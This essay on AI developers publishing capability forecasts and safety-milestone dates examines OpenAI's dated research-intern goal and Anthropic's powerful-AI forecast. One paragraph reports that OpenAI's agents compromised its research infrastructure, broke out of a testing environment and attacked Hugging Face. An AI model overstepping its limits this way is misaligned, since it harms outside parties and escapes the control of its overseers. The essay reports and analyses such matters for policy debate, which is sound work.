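# Should AI developers publish forecasts of capabilities and dates for safety milestones?

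## What forward guidance from an AI developer is, and why it is disputed

Forward guidance is what an institution tells the public about its own future so that others can plan. The term comes from central banking, where Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023) describes it as public communication about the likely path of short-term interest rates. Some AI developers now do something similar by announcing what they expect their systems to be able to do by a certain time, how much computing power they will build, and which safety measures they will have ready. Supporters think this gives governments and the public time to prepare and lets outsiders hold companies to what they said. Critics expect companies to manage their published targets, rivals to race, and the public to be misled when the guidance turns out wrong.

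### What a developer can publish in advance

An imaginary developer, Lab X, could publish a capability forecast, such as "By the end of next year our best model will probably do a month of a skilled programmer's work without help." It could publish a safety milestone, which is a safety measure, test or argument that it will finish by a given date or before its models reach a given ability: "Before any of our models runs experiments unsupervised, an outside team will test whether our staff can shut it down." It could also publish a scaling plan for computing power, such as "We will have two gigawatts of data centres running by summer 2028."

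These statements are easier to interpret together. More computing power generally produces more capable models, so a scaling plan is indirect evidence about capabilities. A safety milestone is hard to judge without knowing roughly when the dangerous capability it addresses will arrive. A developer that publishes only a capability forecast tells people what is coming but not whether the developer will be ready for it.

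It also matters whether Lab X publishes a statement as a forecast, a target or a commitment. Suppose it writes that it will have a safety test running by March 2028, and it misses that date. If the statement was a forecast, Lab X was wrong but not necessarily at fault. If it gave the test a 70% chance, a single miss is little evidence of bad forecasting, since forecasts at 70% should miss three times in ten. If the statement was a target, Lab X failed to meet it, though a company can sensibly set a target that it privately expects to miss. If it was a commitment, Lab X broke its word. Commitments only make sense for things within the company's control, so Lab X can promise to pay for an outside test but can't honestly promise that the model will pass.

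The wording of a company's policy often leaves unclear whether a statement is a promise or an expectation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big steps like pausing development. A company can take credit for such a sentence as a promise and later say it was only an expectation.

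### Dates, conditions and reports

Forward guidance can be date-based, such as "by March 2028", or condition-based, such as "before any model crosses this threshold". Anyone can check a date, but if the dangerous ability arrives in 2027, Lab X can meet its March 2028 milestone and still be too late. Condition-based guidance moves with the technology, but someone, usually the developer, has to decide whether the condition has arisen. A government also can't use a condition to decide which year's budget should pay for its own preparations.

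Guidance differs from reports on models that already exist. Developers commonly publish a model card or system card, which describes how they trained a model, how it performed in tests before release and what its limits are. These cards are valuable but retrospective. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in their own laboratories. That disclosure would come before the product launch but still after the capability existed. Google, by contrast, gave guidance when it warned that its Gemini models could reach a critical level of cyber capability in the "next few months", a warning quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*.

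The difference matters because some of the risk comes before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should try to forecast what future models will be able to do, and avoid building ones that their safeguards can't handle. A report on a finished model can't help developers decide whether to build it.

### Frontier safety policies, capability thresholds and safety cases

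A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies differ a good deal; for example, eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development.

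Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives a typical case in which the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use weapons of mass harm. Most of the guidance in these policies is therefore condition-based. Readers learn what the developer intends to do if a model becomes dangerous, but usually not when the developer expects that to happen.

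A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments in safety cases for advanced AI: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. As models grow more capable, developers can no longer use the first argument and have to rely on the other two, which are harder to make. A developer might set publishing a safety case before deployment as a safety milestone, but the worth of that milestone depends almost entirely on the quality of the argument.

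### The case for guidance

There are two arguments for publishing forecasts and safety milestone dates. The first is that publishing helps people prepare, which assumes that developers know things outsiders do not and that advance notice is useful. The second is that it makes developers accountable, which assumes that outsiders can check a published goal. Either argument could hold without the other, since a forecast might be excellent for planning but useless for holding anyone to account.

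Developers clearly know more about their present systems than outsiders do. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders often lack the training data, the results of internal tests and information about safety problems that came up during development. The leading companies also have in-house models that are more capable than any the public can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that developers increasingly use such models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight.

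Knowing more about current AI does not necessarily make developers better at forecasting, and there is only a little evidence on their track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI against 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with strong records on geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic; when they predicted something within six months, a reader who assumed six to 18 months would have done fairly well. This could mean that developers have some insight into future progress, or that company leaders always predict fast progress and progress happened to be fast. A single 18-month period can't show which explanation is right.

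Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, gives the most specific account of how forecasts could help others prepare. Until recently, governments first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. If they knew the expected training dates and capability level, outside testers could reserve staff for the weeks when the model will be ready, cyber agencies could plan their defences, and schools and retraining services could start adapting. The companies already have this information, so publishing it should take little effort. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes much further and favours making almost all experiments and training runs public immediately, mainly to improve decisions by governments and companies.

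Forward guidance helps only if it gives more notice than the preparation takes. A few months may be plenty for a testing team but is far too short for a legislature, since major laws typically take years while the best systems improve from month to month. Somebody also has to act on the notice, and Belfield mostly assumes this will happen rather than showing it.

Belfield points out that outsiders can check a developer's statements against one another before they can check them against events. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing power and data that go into a model and how well it performs. If Lab X expects a modest model but plans an enormous training run, its statements are inconsistent. After release, outsiders can check whether the company did what it said. Supporters hope that the prospect of this later check will turn a published date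 into a forcing function, a deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone.

Researchers have studied whether publication has that effect on hospitals and ambulance services. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which some hospitals had their quality ranking published, some received it privately and some received nothing. The hospitals with public rankings made significantly greater efforts to improve. Managers of poorly rated hospitals acted out of concern for reputation; they hadn't expected patients to move to better hospitals, and patients didn't. However, the hypothesis behind the experiment is that performance data change behaviour only when they form a ranking, reach a wide public, make good and bad performers easy to tell apart, and are followed by reports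 that show whether anyone improved. An AI developer's one-off blog post about its own goals meets perhaps one of those conditions.

The existing AI policies are also hard to check. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, and a company may do more than it writes. But accountability depends on the written policy, and the researchers found much of the writing too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

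### Three objections

**Developers will put meeting the target ahead of its purpose.** This objection applies Goodhart's law, which Strathern worded in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had stopped working. Suppose Lab X has promised a safety case by June, and in May the work is half done. It can miss the date in public, delay the model, or publish a thin document and call it a safety case. The thin document is the easiest choice, because everyone can see whether the lab met the date but few can judge the argument. Capability forecasts have a similar problem. Once a chief executive has publicly predicted what the company's models will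 do by 2028, staff have a reason to make the prediction come true, or to loosen the definition until it does.

How much damage this does depends on how far the measure can drift from the purpose. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not especially rare, the highest scores tend to come from the gap, and chasing them can be counterproductive. The theorem is about optimising a numerical measure, so it applies to dated promises only by analogy. The analogy suggests worrying more about a promise to publish a safety case, which a developer could keep by publishing an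 unsound one, than about a promise to hire 50 security engineers, which is hard to keep without actually having them.

British health care offers evidence for both sides. England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland all set ambulance services the target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Only England publicly shamed services that missed the target, and only England met it, but Bevan and Hamblin also examined evidence of gaming there. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, the National Health Service met its hospital waiting-time targets partly by treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of those with more urgent needs. The pressure that gets services to meet a target may therefore also lead them to meet it in ways that defeat its purpose.

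**Rivals will speed up.** If Lab X announces a powerful model for March, a competitor may try to release in February, and testing is one of the few stages it can shorten quickly. Lab X may then cut its own testing in response. Bengio and colleagues call competition that makes firms progressively reduce safety precautions a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls on the leading developers to share "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". Because of this worry, Belfield suggests that some details should go only to trusted governments.

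The argument depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The rival must learn something new from the announcement, which is doubtful in an industry where staff change employers and satellite images show data centres. It must also believe the date and not already be moving as fast as it can. The effect also depends on the type of guidance, since a published safety milestone might press rivals to match it, which is the kind of race supporters want.

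**Wrong guidance can be worse than none.** People who trust a date stop watching for themselves. If Lab X forecasts a dangerous capability for 2030 and it arrives in 2028, a government that scheduled its defences for 2029 may be worse off than one that had no forecast and stayed alert. If the capability doesn't arrive until 2034, the government has wasted money and may ignore the next warning. These errors aren't equally serious, since strengthening a hospital's computer security a year late could do far more harm than doing it two years early.

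The value of guidance depends mainly on what people would have believed without it. By Todd's scoring, the public expected much slower progress than occurred, so even somewhat overoptimistic guidance would have made people's expectations more accurate over that period. In a period when progress stalled, such guidance would make them less accurate.

### What evidence would count

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
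|---|---|---|
| Developers know more about what is coming | Their forecasts beat those of outsiders who had only public information | Outsiders do as well, or developers' errors all lean the way that suits fundraising |
| Notice improves preparation | A government, school or security team acted earlier because of the guidance | Recipients ignored it, or public trends had already prompted them |
| Outsiders can check a published goal | Independent readers agree on whether the developer met it, and a miss has consequences | The wording permits any verdict, or the developer quietly drops the goal |
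| Developers manage to the target | Definitions loosen near the deadline, or work arrives on time and reviewers find it hollow | Developers miss dates openly and deliver the full work later |
| Rivals speed up | A rival shortens testing or advances a release, and its records or staff cite the guidance | Rivals keep their schedules, or knew the plans already |
| Wrong guidance is worse than none | People who relied on it chose worse than people who did not | The guidance was wrong but closer to the truth than what people believed before |

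Most of this evidence is hard to get, because each row depends on knowing what would have happened without the guidance. The ambulance comparison was informative because four countries had the same target and only one used public shaming when it was missed. There is no such clean comparison for AI, because there are few leading developers and they choose for themselves what to publish. A company that announces a safety date may be one that would have met it anyway. So even if a developer meets its published goals more often than a silent rival meets its private ones, that doesn't show that publishing helped.

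## OpenAI's dated goal of an automated AI researcher

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. The case is a rare chance to see whether outsiders can tell if a developer met a published capability goal, and whether the target date pushed the developer to take risks.

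### What OpenAI announced in 2025

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal" but was publishing its goals because their potential impact was so large that openness was in the public interest. Both goals were therefore targets that OpenAI was trying to reach but didn't promise to, though listeners could easily mistake them for forecasts. A reporter for The Information wrote of a "very specific prediction", and Altman later used similar language. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that Altman told developers in September 2026 that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the intern goal within 12 months. OpenAI gave no probability for either goal, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it thought the intern was very unlikely or nearly certain.

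The reported descriptions of OpenAI's two planned systems did not include a task, a success rate or a limit on human help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki described an intern that would significantly accelerate human research and a later system that could run independent projects. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* reports that he said the later system would deliver larger research projects autonomously.

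The only number in the intern goal was the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" that the intern would run on. GPUs are the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. This could mean either that OpenAI would run a huge number of copies at once, which would amount to a large new workforce, or that a single system would need that many chips, which would make it extremely expensive. The two possibilities would have quite different consequences for anyone trying to prepare.

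Altman had a sensible reason for choosing this goal. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him complaining that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, had become "hugely overloaded". He preferred to aim for an automated researcher and define what that meant. A goal about one occupation is easier to check than a goal about all of them, but only once it is defined. Until then, OpenAI could write that its systems seemed "80% of the way to an AI researcher" and leave readers to guess what the scale measured.

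Early sceptics had the same problem. A writer at TechRadar argued that no AI intern would be useful until AI was 100% accurate, a standard that no human intern meets. The writer and OpenAI could have agreed on every fact about a model and still disagreed about whether it counted as an intern.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI filled in the definition over the following year, and the wording of both goals moved.

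| When | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | A "true automated AI researcher", able to run independent projects |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that take a person a few days | A full research system made up of many agents |
| June 2026 | No new wording | A "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, done "in tandem" with its staff |
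| September 2026 | A system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some worth a few days of skilled work | A researcher that works "under human supervision" |

The March wording, which comes from Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows that the length of task the intern should handle was public six months before the deadline. The company therefore didn't invent that part of the definition after it knew the results. But the intern was "autonomous" in March and worked "under human direction" in September, and the September definition also left out the number of GPUs.

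OpenAI changed the later goal more. In June it wrote that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working alongside its staff. The Decoder called this much more cautious than the October goal and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki wrote in the same post that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", so they may have changed their minds about what to build. The June version is so loose that OpenAI could argue it has already met it. A reader who planned around the October version would now have to work out which of three goals the March 2028 date applies to.

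### The evidence OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the company's case for having reached the intern goal. Most of the evidence concerns how much its staff use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work such as writing code and running experiments. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Staff were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period.

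The 3.1 figure is easy to misread because, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, it measures running time rather than discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full agent-workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, also warned against treating the figure as a count of extra researchers. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote in *Fortune* that agents now produced "more than three days of research output" for each day that humans worked. OpenAI hadn't claimed this, and had cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its usage figures. Still, it later reused the number in a post about why customers would find it worth spending more on AI, where a generous reading helps the company.

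Data on whether agents finish their tasks are more relevant. OpenAI had an AI system sort researchers' requests by how long a person would need, then judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents produced. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may well include much of the open-ended work that is hardest for agents, in which case the published success rates are too high.

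OpenAI gave more detail in November, after the declaration. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement might come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

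These figures only cover tasks of up to eight hours, but the definition of the intern includes tasks that take a few days. When the typical task doubled from about three hours to about six, the share that agents completed without help fell from 46% to 35%, or by roughly a quarter. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would complete about 20% of 24-hour tasks (three working days) without help. A human intern with that success rate would need a lot of supervision. This extrapolation is crude, and the true rate could be quite different, especially since researchers choose what they delegate.

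OpenAI's definition allows for that supervision. It requires only that the system "can carry out" such tasks under human direction and sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that often needs human help to finish them still qualifies.

### What outside tests found

The most favourable outside evidence comes from METR, which measures how many hours a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the best public models reached up to 27 hours (more than three working days) on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, so on that trend it would have been around 17 hours, or slightly over two working days, when OpenAI made its declaration. "A few days" was therefore about right or slightly early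 for self-contained tasks with a clear right answer.

METR found 50% success on 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's own researchers saw 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The most likely reason for the gap is that the tasks differ. METR's are self-contained, and success is easy to verify. A request from an OpenAI researcher may depend on a large internal codebase, an earlier experiment or an aim that the researcher never wrote down. OpenAI's automated intern has to handle requests like these.

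METR also tried models on work that calls for judgment, and they did poorly. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The answers weren't online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

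The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses and then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of fixing it. Both finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

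Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The main runs also used Anthropic's Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways in a repeat of one run, but it is older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was releasing around the time of its declaration.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't refute OpenAI's September announcement, because answering an open research question isn't a "well-defined" task under human direction. The study matters much more for the March 2028 goal, at least as OpenAI originally stated it. For the intern, the most relevant result is that the agents could do a week's engineering without a person stepping in, which favours OpenAI.

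### Whether OpenAI met the goal

OpenAI probably met the goal as it defined it in September 2026. Its agents could do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and METR's measurements make that believable without relying on the company's word. Nobody can judge whether OpenAI met the goal as worded in October 2025, because people disagree about what an intern should be able to do. Some would accept an intern who needs help with most day-long assignments, while others would expect one to take a small project from start to finish over a summer.

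Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself. It also noted how much the definition depends on its qualifiers: the tasks are well-defined, a person directs the work, and the horizon is days rather than months. The complaint is a fair criticism of the process, but a weaker reason to think that little has changed, since both the unaided success rates and METR's independent measurements rose quickly.

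Someone who dismisses the announcement as marketing may also miss a real change in how developers build AI. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, the assessment estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds this consistent with what OpenAI had been reporting and is alarmed for that reason. Such critics think OpenAI is broadly right about the progress but wrong to pursue it this fast.

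In interviews for OpenAI's November update, staff complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment, and said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. That goes beyond what most people expect of an intern, and it isn't captured by OpenAI's definition, which focuses on the length of well-defined tasks.

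### What a checkable goal would have said

OpenAI could have written something like this in October 2025: "By 30 September 2026 our agents will complete at least half of 100 research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher two to five working days. Outside researchers will choose the tasks, keep them secret from us and grade the results. A person may write the instructions and step in once per task. We think we have a 60% chance of succeeding."

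A version like this settles what OpenAI left open. A few lucky demonstrations would not meet the required success rate. The limit on interventions specifies how much help is allowed, which was the biggest difference between "autonomous" and "under human direction". Keeping the tasks secret stops the developer from training its models on them. With 100 tasks, chance alone would typically move the score by about five percentage points, so a result of 70% or 30% would be clear, but 52% would not. The stated probability would let outsiders compare the company's confidence with its record over several such goals.

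Conference acceptance would be an easy but unreliable way to do the grading. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice, which showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. Expert grading avoids this but takes days per paper, which is why the study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two. Grading 100 tasks would therefore be expensive, although the cost would be small for a company whose median researcher uses hundreds of dollars of computing a day.

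Finding an outside grader wouldn't have been hard, since METR already tested OpenAI's models, but the terms of such work are more of a problem. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published results. Anthropic let METR share its overall conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside verdict on the intern would have settled the matter only if OpenAI had agreed in advance to let the grader publish it, whatever the result.

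OpenAI could also have defined its goal using the capability thresholds for AI self-improvement in its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" threshold. Two months later, the company had its research intern. These are compatible, because the threshold may be higher than intern-level ability and OpenAI had a stronger model by September. But if OpenAI had said in 2025 where the intern would fall relative to these thresholds, readers would have known whether reaching the goal should also trigger stronger safeguards.

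The field changes so fast that a rigid test written a year ahead might have ended up measuring the wrong thing. But OpenAI could have published a rough definition at once and a precise one in, say, March 2026, before it knew the results. Heaven's article suggests that the company had part of the definition by then.

### Whether the deadline created pressure

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 is some evidence against critics' expectation that a company with a dated goal will cut corners as the date approaches. On 20 July, seven weeks before it declared success, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents had also broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error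 on scored attempts) on its latest models intended for deployment. During this period, most of the computing for reinforcement learning on its Astra models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

So the deadline didn't stop OpenAI from pausing. But this is weak evidence that deadlines don't affect safety decisions, because the pause may have done little to delay the intern goal. OpenAI could declare the goal met based on agents its staff were already using, even if the next model was late. It was also responding to a serious security incident, so carrying on would have been hard to defend. A deadline would more likely affect smaller decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as whether to run another week of tests. There is also no public evidence on whether haste contributed to the incident.

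OpenAI's data also show that a company can pause its most dangerous model and still make progress towards a dated research goal. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers mostly moved to working on other models.

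A sudden improvement in the numbers just before the deadline could also be a sign of pressure. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, noticed that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from roughly $150 in July to about $600 in late August. He guessed that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Later data fit that explanation better than the possibility that managers were telling staff to use more agents. The median had reached $2,400 a day by October, but a surge staged for the deadline should have faded after it passed.

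The public deadline may have helped by giving OpenAI a reason to publish its September post, which Kahn called an "unusually granular picture" of how far a leading company had automated its own research. OpenAI now argues that the law should require developers to track this progress publicly. But Anthropic has published comparable measurements, so OpenAI might have done the same without a deadline.

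Both of the 2025 dates were for capabilities, and neither applied to the five-layer safety strategy that Pachocki presented on the same livestream. The imbalance looked worse by September 2026. On the day OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards its March 2028 goal of an automated researcher, it also admitted that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In a separate essay that Kahn describes, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough, but it has kept the March 2028 date.

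## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, and how well developers predict their own models

In March 2025, seven months before OpenAI announced its research-intern goal, Anthropic made a broader forecast about AI in general. The White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, and Anthropic announced its submission in a blog post that said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That period has now begun, so outsiders can start to judge the forecast. They also have a sceptic's timetable, written in 2025, of what would have to happen along the way.

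### What Anthropic told the government

The term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic said powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It could use any interface that a person doing digital work uses. It would work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when needed. It would also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

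The submission was more cautious than the blog post, saying that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). The word "could" makes this almost impossible to disprove, and leaving out "early" before 2027 extends the period to December of that year. Yet the same document said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. An official who read only the submission would have seen a firm forecast only of powerful AI by January 2029, while a reader of the blog post would have concluded that Anthropic expected it within two years.

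Anthropic used the forecast to support requests for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, tighter export controls on chips and wider use of AI in government. All of these could help its business, which gave it a motive to predict that powerful AI would arrive early. But it also asked the government to build its own capacity to test AI models, and said developers, including Anthropic, should be required to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged.

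### A sceptic's timetable

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gave Anthropic credit for making a forecast at all and then tried to make it precise enough to be proved wrong. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could do three kinds of work with almost no human help: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

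Greenblatt then worked backwards from Anthropic's forecast to work out what would have to happen in 2026. He took *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027, and compressed its timeline to about 60% of its length. This gave him a set of milestones that Anthropic had never published but that its forecast seemed to imply.

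| Date | What Anthropic's forecast seemed to require |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers about 1.3 times as productive (the starting point) |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as productive; AI completes most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times; AI completes most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times; AI completes most tasks that take many months |
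| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt thought there was about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he had to guess its probability, which he put at about 50%.

Greenblatt's main reason for doubt was METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. On the trend he used, AI would reach 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. He halved such figures to allow for the messier work inside AI companies, which gives about one working day, far short of the full automation of engineering that the timetable requires by then.

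He also thought that faster engineering would speed up AI progress less than people might expect. Progress depends on computing power and data as well as labour, so making engineers ten times as fast might speed it up by only about 70%. He expected the last stage of automation to be slow, because AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Even after AI had automated engineering, powerful AI might be another one to four years away.

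Greenblatt had some sympathy for one counterargument. In 18 months, AI had gone from barely working as a software agent to being fairly good at it. METR's trend was short, and someone who distrusted it could reasonably expect another 18 months of improvement to produce powerful AI. This made him less certain, and he described even a 6% chance as very concerning.

Anthropic's leaders had made one earlier prediction that could serve as a milestone. Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps "essentially all" of it within a year. Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction hadn't come true on time, though he found the situation complicated. He also thought the prediction was a poor test. AI was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code, but the company's staff estimated it made them only 20–40% faster.

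### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

AI is well behind the timetable on the length of tasks it can do. Greenblatt's halving rule reduces METR's November figure of 27 hours to less than two working days, while the timetable required two weeks by June. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks looks even weaker, because it is below what even Greenblatt, the sceptic, expected for the end of 2026, whereas METR's figure is well above the trend he used. The tasks differ too much to say which comparison is fairer.

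Evidence about the pace of progress is much more favorable to Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times. The estimate is based on an index that combines the results of Anthropic's models on many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

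From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Greenblatt associated the same speed-up with engineers working ten times as fast. In his timetable, engineers pass the point of working five times as fast in September 2026, and AI replaces them by December. So if METR's estimate and Greenblatt's conversion are both right, Anthropic is roughly on schedule.

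Both lines of evidence could be sound if AI speeds up research mostly by doing huge numbers of short tasks under supervision, without being able to finish long ones alone. But the estimate of the speed-up is also uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

Amodei doesn't seem to think powerful AI has arrived. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for only a year or two longer. Taken literally, that means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as hoping that a slowdown could provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

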